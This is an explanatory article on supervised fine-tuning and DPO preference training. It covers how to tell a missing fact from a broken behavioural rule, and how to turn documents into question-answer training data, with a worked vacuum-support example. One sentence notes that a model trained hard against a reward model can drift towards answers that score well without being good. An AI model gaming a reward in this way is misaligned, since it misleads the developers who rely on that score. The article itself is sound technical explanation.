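# Supervised fine-tuning for new facts and for rules of style and behaviour in language models

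## How supervised fine-tuning and preference training change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training are two ways of changing a language model after its long initial training. In SFT, a developer collects prompts with a good answer to each and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. In preference training, the developer supplies judgements about which of several answers is better, and training makes answers like the better ones more probable. Developers use both methods to correct models that lack a fact or break a rule. For example, a hospital's assistant may not have the new visiting hours, or it may give dosage advice that the hospital forbids. Practitioners disagree about which method suits which correction, and two of their rules of thumb contradict each other. Judging between these rules of thumb takes some knowledge of what each method does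 to a model.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text. At each position, they adjust the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, many writing styles and many facts, because a model predicts text better if, for example, it gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is".

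A pretrained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that model further, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

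Both models produced the right name, so the further training can hardly have taught the name. The training changed the form of the answer. In what Lambert calls the elicitation interpretation, training after pretraining mostly draws out abilities that the pretrained model already has. A model may have a fact in its weights (storage) and still not produce it when someone asks (elicitation). A developer cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether storage or elicitation has failed.

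Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as pretraining in the same way, but in smaller steps. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's online RLHF Book puts the usual learning rate, which scales each step, at 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, another model from the Allen Institute, the peak rate fell from 0.0003 in pretraining to 0.00001 in SFT. The developer chooses the examples and the size of the steps, but not where in the weights a new fact or manner goes.

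### The SFT loss

Training needs a number to push down. That number, the loss, measures how badly the model did on an example. In SFT it is

loss = −log p(answer | prompt)

where p(answer | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to exactly that answer after that prompt, and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose the right answer is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero.

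The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the earlier tokens, so the answer's loss is the sum of the tokens' losses. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 contribute 0.11 and 0.69, for a total of 0.80. Pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference, as the RLHF Book explains, is that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

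The SFT loss treats every token of the answer alike. Training on "Thank you for asking! The ward opens at two" raises the probability of both the courtesy and the opening time. The loss therefore gives no reason to regard SFT as specifically a method for teaching facts or for teaching style. It also has no term that penalises a particular bad answer, which matters when the aim is to prohibit something.

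Supervised fine-tuning datasets vary widely in size. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and checking whether they help. The Tülu 3 team, which wanted to build a general assistant, used about a million.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference training usually uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The answer the judge preferred is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. In a made-up example from OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a customer asks how to review a product. The chosen answer politely explains where to click, while the rejected one is "Yo, just leave some quick stars or whatever, it's chill!"

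A preference pair does not include the reason one answer was rejected. Here the reason is easy to guess, but pairs often differ in several ways at once. The sample pair in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* documentation answers a question about how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen answer gives a high and a low temperature, and the rejected answer says only that it is not particularly cold. The chosen answer is longer, more detailed and richer in facts, and a single pair cannot show which of those differences the judge cared about, though many pairs can if the developer has picked them well.

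Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the simplest common way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older, more laborious procedure, which is why its formula looks odd.

The older procedure assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer has a score and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(score of A − score of B). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The developer first trains a separate network to predict the scores from preference pairs, then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training, usually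 just after SFT. A setting called beta sets the weight of the penalty.

This penalised problem has a known solution. The best possible model gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(score/beta), with everything rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that equation round. If the best model follows from the scores, the scores also follow from the model: an answer's score is beta times the logarithm of p/p_ref, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. (Here p is the answer's probability under the model and p_ref its probability under the reference.) Computing that last quantity would mean summing over every possible answer. But a comparison between two answers to the same prompt needs only the difference of their scores, and in the difference the troublesome quantity cancels. The separate scoring network is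 then unnecessary. What remains is

loss = −log σ(beta × margin)

margin = log [p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)] − log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)]

The margin measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one since preference training began. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, the margin is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 for every pair, even pairs where the model already strongly favours the chosen answer.

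If beta is 0.1 and training has brought the margin to 10 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), then beta times the margin is 1, σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss has fallen to 0.313. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown about 22,000-fold, but the change per token is modest. If each answer is 100 tokens long, it is enough for each chosen token to become about 5% more likely and each rejected token about 5% less likely.

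Beta determines how soon the training has had enough:

| Margin (nats) | Loss at beta 0.1 | Loss at beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.049 | below 0.001 |

A beta of 0.5 keeps the model fairly near the reference because moving beyond 10 nats barely reduces the loss, whereas at 0.1 training keeps pushing the model well past that point. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

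Calling beta "high" or "low" means little without the number, because AWS and OpenAI use different scales. AWS's guide to fine-tuning Amazon's Nova models, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, allows values from 0.001 to 0.5 and describes 0.1 as the higher, more cautious setting. On OpenAI's scale of 0 to 2, 0.1 counts as aggressive. OpenAI's 2025 guide calls a value around 1 a sensible starting point but uses 0.1 in its worked example.

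Lambert contrasts SFT, which trains on tokens, with preference training, which trains on whole responses. DPO still computes probabilities token by token, but it updates the model based on a comparison between two whole answers. The formula therefore allows the chosen answer's probability to fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further.

### Rewards, and three other tools

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and the training procedure scores each one and makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with the same penalty for drifting from a reference model. The score can come from a reward model, the separate scoring network used in the older procedure. This is a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, trained on preference pairs with the loss −log σ(score of chosen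 − score of rejected). Lambert stresses that this score is only a proxy for what people want, and that a model trained hard against it can drift towards answers that score well without being good. Where a program can check the answer, the developer can instead use a verifiable reward, such as whether a calculation is correct or a text stays under a word limit. In Lambert's account, the Tülu 3 recipe combined these methods, starting with SFT, then training on about a million preference pairs, and then using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. The pairs were on-policy data, meaning the answers were sampled from the model in training rather than written by people or other models.

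LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for SFT or preference training. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, using matrices of rank 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. AWS considers LoRA sufficient for most uses of DPO, but says that updating all the weights may align the model better.

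Continued pretraining extends the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in documents that aren't divided into prompts and answers. AWS suggests it for large collections of company material, such as internal documents and transcripts. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. When a question comes in, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, where the model can use them to answer.

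### Two opposing rules of thumb

Some people advise using SFT for facts and preference training for behaviour, though they rarely put it so bluntly. The closest statement comes from a talk by Sumedha Swamy, who leads product management for developer experiences in the AWS group that makes SageMaker AI. Kazuya reproduces the talk from an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Swamy presented SFT as the way to teach a model domain knowledge, including a company's terminology and procedures, and DPO as the way to teach judgement and style. This division has some appeal because a question with its answer looks like a fact to memorise, whereas a brand's voice is hard to define but easy to recognise when comparing two versions.

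The talk presented no experiment to support this division, and AWS's own documentation does not follow it. AWS's *Customization techniques* page recommends SFT for style and format as well as for domain knowledge. But its *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* guide recommends retrieval for new knowledge.

The opposing rule is **"fine-tune for form, not facts"**. Kadous and Hakhamaneshi argued for it in *Fine tuning is for form, not facts*, an essay from Anyscale, a company that sells tools for training and running models. They said that fine-tuning works well for a dialect, a résumé format or the house style of an insurer's letters, but badly for new concepts. They replaced every "Romeo" with "Bob" in a text of Shakespeare's plays, trained a six-billion-parameter model on it, and had the model complete sentences about the man Juliet loved. When the prompt gave R as the first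 letter of his name, the model answered Romeo in four completions out of five. When the prompt gave B, the model answered Barnardine four times and Benvolio once, but never Bob.

This is weak evidence for such a broad rule. The test used ten completions from one small model, and the five with the letter R could not have shown that it had learned about Bob, because the prompt ruled out his name. The test also tried to overwrite one of the best-known names in literature, which may be much harder than adding a fact that doesn't conflict with what the model has already learned. The training text was a set of plays, with no questions and answers, so under the definitions used here the test was continued pretraining on a very small text and provides little evidence about SFT.

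Support for the rule is not limited to that test. OpenAI's 2025 guide similarly recommends SFT for tone and format, and retrieval for entirely new knowledge. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, argues that SFT can directly teach concise paragraphs, valid JSON or a professional tone if the examples are consistent. Microsoft lists domain specialisation, style and tone together among the uses of SFT, without taking either side.

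Both losses can be used to train either facts or style. An SFT answer can contain a new telephone number or a new tone of voice, and a preference pair can contrast a right date with a wrong one or a polite sentence with a rude one. Choosing between the two rules therefore requires evidence beyond the mathematics. If the first rule is right, training on question-and-answer examples should leave a model able to use new facts, but good examples of tone should not be enough without preferences. If the second is right, the examples of tone should be enough, but the model should fail to learn the new facts. The results may differ between reciting a fact and using it, or between usually keeping a tone and obeying a rule in every answer.

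## Finding out whether a failure is a missing fact or a broken rule

Suppose an appliance maker runs a support assistant for its cordless vacuum cleaners, and the assistant has four faults. It tells customers that the warranty lasts two years, although the company extended it to three last spring. Its tone is cold, and many of its answers exceed the company's 120-word limit. It also sometimes advises customers with a weak battery to open the battery pack, which is sealed because the cells inside can catch fire.

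The answers alone don't show whether a failure is a missing fact or a broken rule. The warranty failure looks like a missing fact and the other three look like bad behaviour, but the model may give the battery advice because it has no information that the pack is sealed, and the long answers because its prompt never mentioned a limit. Before training anything, a developer can check by asking the same question in many ways, putting the missing fact or rule in the prompt, and counting failures over many answers.

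### Asking the same question many times

A model's answer to a question varies with the surrounding text and the random choice of tokens. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used this variation to grade questions by how reliably a model answers them correctly. They applied their scheme, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), to PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained.

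They put each question into ten different few-shot prompts, each of which shows the model four solved questions of the same kind before the real one. These examples show what form an answer should take without revealing the answer to the real question. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer, where the program always picks the most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, where it picks at random but favours probable tokens. That makes 170 answers per question, and the grade depends on which of them are right.

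| Grade | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of questions | Accuracy after SFT on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% | 14.1% |
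| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% | 1.8% |

The last column is a check on the grades. The fine-tuning data contained none of the test questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining, and its accuracy fell steeply from grade to grade. Using ten prompts was worthwhile because with fewer, more of the questions graded Unknown were answerable later. In a preliminary comparison, asking the model whether a given answer was true was also less effective than SLiCK at identifying unknown facts.

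The model has stored a HighlyKnown fact and recalls it readily. If the assistant still gets such a fact wrong in use, the cause is probably something else in its prompt, such as an outdated document. MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown grades suggest a failure of elicitation, since the model produces the answer only under some conditions. SFT can help here without adding any facts. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on MaybeKnown questions instead of HighlyKnown ones, accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. An Unknown grade suggests that the model hasn't stored the fact. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later used the HighlyKnown and Unknown grades in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* to measure how new facts disturb old ones.

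For the vacuum warranty, a date may be enough to show that the fact is missing. If the company announced the extension after the model's training data ends, the new term can't be in the weights. If the dates don't settle it, the 170 answers will help, but the developer should also look at the wrong ones. When asked where Benedict is, PaLM 2-S answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which looks like guessing. An assistant that answers "two years" all 170 times would also be graded Unknown for the three-year term, but it has firmly learned the old term, and any new training will have to overcome that.

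Guessing can also push a grade too high. Warranties usually last one, two, three or five years, so a model with no information may output "three" once in 160 samples, which is enough for a grade of WeaklyKnown. Asking about something harder to guess, such as the date from which the extension applies, is safer.

### Facts that are stored but don't come out

To measure how often elicitation is the problem, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions correctly, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other might ask which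 band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, failures fell to 11–12%. For well-documented facts, then, a wrong answer from a strong model is more likely to result from failed recall than from a missing fact. A manufacturer's warranty terms are much more obscure than most of Wikipedia, and Calderon and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other kinds of text.

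Their results do suggest a better way to vary the question. Rewording alone made no significant difference to overall performance in any of 104 comparisons, although the answer to a single question may still change with its wording. Reversing the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. A developer who has tried five phrasings of "How long is the warranty?" would probably learn more by asking which products carry a three-year warranty, letting the model reason first, or offering a multiple-choice question.

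Multiple-choice questions test recognition, which can survive when recall fails. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one subject fell from 65.0% to 44.0% on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The tests covered different facts, so this doesn't prove that the model could still recognise the answers it had stopped producing. To show that, a developer needs to ask about the same fact in both forms and repeat the multiple-choice question with the options shuffled, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

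Even a grade of Unknown doesn't prove that a fact is absent. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. This matters more for theories of what models store than for the appliance maker, who has to do something about an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts, whatever the reason.

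### Putting the fact or the rule in the prompt

The developer can next add "All cordless models have a three-year warranty" to the prompt and ask again. If the assistant now answers correctly, it can use the fact when given it, and either retrieval or training might supply the fact. If it still says two years, or misjudges whether a vacuum bought 30 months ago is covered, the problem is in how it uses information, and training the same sentence into the weights is unlikely to help.

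OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* recommends sorting failures in much the same way. It compares a model to a student taking an exam. A model that has outdated information or lacks proprietary information is like a student without the textbook, and the remedy is to put the relevant information in the prompt. A model that gets the tone or formatting wrong, or reasons inconsistently, is like a student who missed the classes, and it needs to be shown many examples of the task.

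The guide also uses few-shot examples as a diagnostic test. OpenAI had GPT-4 correct mistakes in Icelandic sentences and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4 scored 62 without examples and 70 with three. OpenAI concluded that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that its behaviour needed work. SFT on 1,000 examples then raised the score to 87, while adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model's prompt lowered it by four points. These results fit the diagnosis but don't prove it, because a thousand corrected sentences contain a good deal of Icelandic spelling and grammar, and the model may have learned some facts about the language along with the task.

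The same test works for rules. If adding "Be warm and friendly" to the prompt makes the assistant friendly, the model could already write that way and only its default was wrong. That line may be enough to fix the problem. If adding "Use at most 120 words" shortens most answers but leaves some at 150, the model doesn't reliably follow the rule even when it is in the prompt.

The battery fault needs two separate additions: the fact that the pack is sealed and dangerous to open, and the rule that the assistant must never advise opening it. If adding the fact alone stops the advice, what looked like a safety breach was partly due to a missing fact. If the assistant correctly says the pack is sealed when asked, but elsewhere still tells a customer to pry it open, the fault is a broken rule, and more facts about batteries probably won't fix it.

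### Counting failures

The tests so far show what a model can do. To find out what it usually does, the developer has to count how often it fails. What qualifies as a failure depends on whether the requirement is a tone or a rule.

A tone is a general manner of writing that examples can show, and readers judge it on the whole answer. If one reply in fifty is a little stiff, customers will still think of the assistant as friendly. A rule applies to every answer in its scope, and often prohibits something. If one reply in fifty tells a customer to open a lithium battery, the assistant has broken the rule, even if the other 49 replies follow it.

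The word limit is also a rule, though a breach does little harm and a program can detect it. A company can turn part of its tone into a rule, for instance by banning jokes in replies to customers who report an injury. The deciding factor is whether the company can tolerate an occasional lapse, not how the requirement is worded.

OpenAI's guide suggests having at least 20 test questions with correct answers before trying anything more elaborate than prompting. Twenty are enough to notice a cold tone or a wrong warranty term, but usually too few to catch a breach that occurs once in a hundred answers. The questions also have to give the assistant an opportunity to break the rule. It might talk about opening batteries if a customer's vacuum dies after five minutes, their battery has swollen, or they have found cheap replacement cells online, but not if they ask about delivery times.

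For the appliance maker, the results could look like this (the figures are invented):

| Fault | Without help | With the fact or rule in the prompt | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "Two years" in all 170 answers | Right every time | Missing fact, with an outdated one in its place |
| Tone | Cold in most answers | Friendly in nearly all | Wrong default, and the model can do better |
| 120-word limit | Half the answers too long | One in ten too long | Incomplete compliance |
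| Sealed battery | Advises opening in 9 of 500 answers | Advises opening in 2 of 500, though it says the pack is sealed when asked | Broken rule |

### Ten tones and 259 articles

Diagnosing a failure doesn't show whether SFT can repair it. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) compared teaching style with teaching facts by training the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on tones of voice and on recent events.

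The researchers had a language model rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,500 short exchanges with a user in ten tones: formal, informal, humorous, optimistic, pessimistic, disinterested, sarcastic, melancholic, condescending and sycophantic. They used LoRA to train three models per tone, each on roughly 500 to 700 exchanges, for 40 passes through the data. The models then answered 100 prompts that were not in the training data. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash received ten answers to the same prompt and had to match them to the ten tones.

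The evaluator matched 96.3% of the answers correctly, and in 94.7% of cases it matched all ten. Random matching would get one answer in ten right on average. Since 3.7% of answers were mismatched but only 5.3% of sets contained a mismatch, a flawed set had on average about seven wrong matches out of ten. Confusing two similar tones, such as sarcastic and condescending, would produce only two. Some of the errors may therefore have come from the evaluator mishandling a whole list, in which case the trained models did better than the score indicates.

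For the facts, Zhao and colleagues collected 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training data ended. They trained three models on the full text, again with LoRA and 40 passes. From each article, a language model extracted three to five facts that nobody could have known before 2024 and turned each into an exam question. The answer to one question was the heat index recorded in Iba, Philippines, on 28 April 2024 (53 °C). The trained models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

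The two experiments differed in at least four ways, any of which could have produced the gap, so the result is weaker support for "fine-tune for form, not facts" than it first appears. The researchers estimate that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of separate facts, many of them dates and measurements. The tone models were trained on conversations and tested on similar ones, whereas the other models were trained on long articles and tested on short questions.

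### Separating the causes

Zhao and colleagues trained nearly 700 models, varying the number of facts (20, 200 or 4,000), the kind of fact (numerical, categorical or emotional) and the subject, which was a real entity from Wikipedia, an invented counterpart, or a persona for the model to adopt, such as a park ranger named Leif. They wrote the training data as direct questions and answers, longer conversations, role-play, articles, or reasoning problems that used a fact along the way. They then tested each model in six ways, which included asking plain questions, filling gaps in an article, and solving problems that required the fact without asking for it, for a total of roughly 4,000 experiments.

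Several controls make the comparisons more informative than most. The facts were invented, so the models couldn't have seen them in pretraining. Every format had about 200,000 characters of training text per subject. The researchers also used the prompt test described above, keeping only questions that a model could answer with the facts in its prompt, so a failure after training reflects the training and not an impossible question.

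The format of the training data mattered a great deal. Question-and-answer data gave the best or nearly the best results on every test except reasoning. It even beat articles at filling gaps in articles, a task that would seem to favour article training. Articles gave low accuracy throughout, especially on direct questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have trouble reaching a fact in the middle of a long memorised text, but they didn't test this explanation. The 200,000 characters of question-and-answer data made about 777 pairs for 20 facts, or nearly 40 per fact.

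In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, models trained on the same facts retained 48% of them when the training task was answering questions or filling in blanks, but only 17% when it was translation and 20% when it was converting text to JSON. An appliance maker who wants to teach a model the new warranty by SFT should therefore not train only on the press release.

Numbers were harder to learn than categories. The trained models nearly always got the order of magnitude right, but they often got the exact figure wrong. When asked how many people had donated to an invented campaign, a model answered 912 instead of 578. Emotional facts, such as how a baker feels when her dough rises, were at least as easy to learn as categorical ones. The researchers have no convincing explanation for why numbers were harder. This is a problem for customer support, where many of the facts that change are prices,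 dates and durations.

Accuracy also fell roughly along a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of data and the number of training passes rose too. There is less evidence for this trend than for the others, because the largest settings were expensive and had only one run each, while most settings had ten.

Models that answered a direct question correctly often failed to use the fact within a longer chain of reasoning. For example, an assistant could learn to say that the warranty lasts three years and still turn away a customer whose vacuum broke after 30 months. Training on reasoning problems gave the best results on tests of this kind of reasoning, but accuracy remained fairly low and the models became worse at direct questions.

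Finally, it made little difference whether the facts concerned a real entity, an invented one or the model's own persona. This comparison bore most directly on the distinction between form and facts. If SFT were suited to changing how a model presents itself but not to teaching it about the world, the personas should have been clearly easier to learn.

### "A distinction without a difference"

From these results, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the divide between customising a model and giving it knowledge is "a distinction without a difference". They also argue, without relying on experiments, that small steps can lead from style to fact without crossing an obvious border. Writing in British English is close to writing as if one were British, which is close to acting like an athlete who plays for England. That is close to acting as if England had won the 2025 World Cup, which is hardly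 different from learning that England won.

However, a series of small steps doesn't show that the two ends are alike. Most of the evidence has to come from the grid, which supports a narrower conclusion. When amount, format and test are similar, a model learns facts about itself about as easily as facts about other things. But the persona tests measured knowledge of facts, such as how many miles of trail Leif is familiar with or how he expresses his enthusiasm, and a model can say that it speaks with enthusiasm without doing so.

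The narrower conclusion still counts against the rules of thumb that style needs preference training and that SFT can't teach facts. Models learned ten recognisable tones from several hundred examples of each, without any preference pairs, and they learned small sets of facts well from questions and answers. "Form, not facts" may still describe common practice, because people who want to add facts often have thousands of them, many numerical, in documents. But in that case the number, kind and format of the facts explain the poor results, and a developer can change at least the format.

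These findings come only from models in the Gemini 1.5 family, which is now two years old, and all the training used LoRA. The patterns were the same in the larger Pro and the smaller Flash model, which is somewhat reassuring, but the percentages may be quite different for newer models.

More importantly for the support assistant, the study tested tones, not rules. The evaluator had to put ten answers in the right places, so a sarcastic answer needed only to be more sarcastic than the other nine. The score doesn't measure how often answers fell short of a fixed standard. None of the models had to stay under a word limit in every answer or avoid a particular piece of advice. Zhao and colleagues also chose persona facts that wouldn't conflict with Gemini's safety training, so the study didn't test safety limits. Their 96.3% is good evidence that SFT could make the assistant friendlier, but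 it is almost no evidence about whether SFT would stop the assistant from telling customers to open the battery, or whether preference training would do it better.

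## Teaching new facts by supervised fine-tuning

The appliance maker's assistant was trained on the old two-year warranty, not the new three-year one. Suppose the company wants the model itself to know the new term, rather than putting it in every prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that training on questions and answers worked much better than training on articles, so most of the work is turning the press release into questions and answers.

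### Turning a document into training data

Suppose the announcement is that every cordless vacuum bought on or after 1 January 2024 has a three-year warranty, while those bought earlier keep their two-year warranty. The developer first splits the text into atomic facts, statements that each make a single claim and make sense on their own. For example, "It now lasts three years" becomes "Cordless vacuums bought on or after 1 January 2024 have a three-year warranty", because a reader couldn't tell what "it" refers to. A language model can do the splitting. In *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 to break up compound sentences and replace pronouns with full names. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* used the same approach to get 126 facts from reports on seven events of 2024.

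The next step is to remove facts the model already knows, since they would make the training look more successful than it was. *FineTuneBench* (2024), a test of commercial fine-tuning services, asked GPT-4o each candidate question and dropped the ones it answered correctly.

For each remaining fact, the developer writes perhaps ten questions with answers. Some could look like this (all invented):

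| Purpose | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | How long is the warranty on a cordless vacuum bought in 2025? | Three years from the date of purchase. |
| Different wording | I've just bought your cordless vacuum. How long am I covered if it breaks? | You're covered for three years from the day you bought it. |
| Reverse direction | Which of your vacuums have a three-year warranty? | All cordless models bought on or after 1 January 2024. |
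| Consequence | I bought my cordless vacuum on 10 February 2025. When does the warranty end? | On 10 February 2028, three years after you bought it. |
| Older purchases | How long was the warranty on a cordless vacuum bought in 2022? | Two years. The three-year warranty applies to purchases from 1 January 2024. |

Varying the answers as well as the questions probably helps. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025) trained models on several answers to the same question. This was one part of a method that improved token-level recall (the share of the right answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer) by up to 10% in relative terms, so the varied answers may account for only some of the gain.

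Training then applies the ordinary SFT loss to the answers. The developer also needs test questions that are not in the training data, preferably written by a different person or model. Questions generated from the same prompt tend to share phrasing, and a model can do well on them after learning little more than that phrasing.

### Counting tokens or counting facts

Mecklenburg and colleagues at Microsoft tried this procedure on a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. They took Wikipedia articles about five sporting events of 2023 and, for comparison, one about the 2018 football World Cup, which the model already knew about. They built training sets from each article in two ways. In the token-based sets, GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about each section until together they were 1, 5 or 10 times as long as the section. In the fact-based sets, it wrote 1, 5 or 10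 question-answer pairs for every atomic fact.

Before training, the model correctly answered 6–24% of the token-based test questions about the 2023 events, compared with 71% for 2018. Training on the smallest token-based set more than doubled its accuracy on each 2023 event, and the fivefold sets brought further large gains. Going from fivefold to tenfold improved accuracy by a relative 27% for the Cricket World Cup but only 1% for the American college basketball tournament.

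Uneven coverage explains part of this. Mecklenburg and colleagues compared the questions with the list of atomic facts and found that about 20% of the facts had no question, even in the tenfold sets, while one fact about the Women's World Cup had more than 25. The test questions came from the same process, so they tended to miss the same facts. For the 2023 events, the models trained on fivefold token-based sets scored 13–37% lower, in relative terms, on a test that covered every fact. A developer who asks a model for a thousand questions about the warranty announcement could end up with hundreds about the three years and none about the January cut-off.

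With the fact-based sets, accuracy rose more steadily as the number of questions per fact increased. But these sets were also longer. The set with one question per fact was about twice the length of the article, and sets with ten were 20–29 times its length. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of even coverage. One result suggests that length wasn't the only factor. The tenfold token-based set lowered accuracy on the 2018 World Cup, whereas the largest fact-based set, at about 21 times the article's length, did not.

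Adding more questions about each fact also helped more than repeating the same ones. For all six articles, training on ten questions per fact for three passes through the data worked better than training on five questions for six passes, although the amount of training was about the same. For some articles the difference was only 3–5%.

This is good evidence that SFT can teach a model facts it has never seen, but weaker evidence that SFT is the best way to supply them, because none of the trained models did as well as GPT-4 with retrieval over the same articles. Mecklenburg and colleagues saw signs that they had trained too little, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The test mostly used new questions about the trained facts, so it measured recall and provides little evidence about whether the model could apply the facts.

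### Why training on a statement may not produce answers

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared retrieval with further training and found that retrieval worked better. The training was continued pretraining on passages from documents, including Wikipedia articles on recent events, so the result is not direct evidence about SFT. The training worked better when the models saw each passage in more paraphrases, which suggests that seeing too few wordings of each fact was part of the problem.

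Training with either the SFT loss or the pretraining loss raises the probability of a token after the particular text that precedes it. Suppose the press release says, "Following feedback from our customers, and in keeping with our commitment to quality, we are extending our cordless warranty to three years." Training makes "three" more probable after that preamble, but a customer's question contains hardly any of it.

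Allen-Zhu and Li studied this problem in 2023 with small models trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about the people in it, even after SFT on questions about other people. The models could answer when the biographies appeared in several wordings and sentence orders. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that varied text leads a model to associate a person's university or birthplace with the person's name, while a single wording lets it rely on the preceding words.

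The order in which a training sentence states a fact also matters. Berglund and colleagues, who named this effect the reversal curse, fine-tuned models on made-up statements of the form "A is B", such as a sentence naming a fictitious person as the composer of a fictitious piece. The models could name the piece when given the person, but were no better than chance at naming the person when given the piece. This is less surprising given the loss, because training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but does not directly raise the probability of A after B.

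Strong models have much less trouble with this when the facts are well documented. Calderon and colleagues, for example, measured only a modest drop for GPT-5. One likely reason is that famous facts appear on the web in both directions. Facts about a vacuum cleaner's warranty won't, so the training data has to include the reversed questions.

Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that models generally handled reversals and simple deductions better when the statements were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them. They partly fixed this by having a model work out the deductions from statements in its prompt, then adding those deductions to the fine-tuning data. The appliance maker could do the same by giving a model the announcement, asking for everything that follows from it, and checking the list before training on it.

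### Writing many documents from one

Another remedy is to keep training on documents but write far more of them. In synthetic continued pretraining, which Yang, Band and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model produces a large body of text from a small source. In their method, EntiGraph, the model first lists the entities in the source, such as people, products and concepts. It then writes about how pairs or groups of three entities are related according to the source. Finally, the developer continues pretraining on the generated text.

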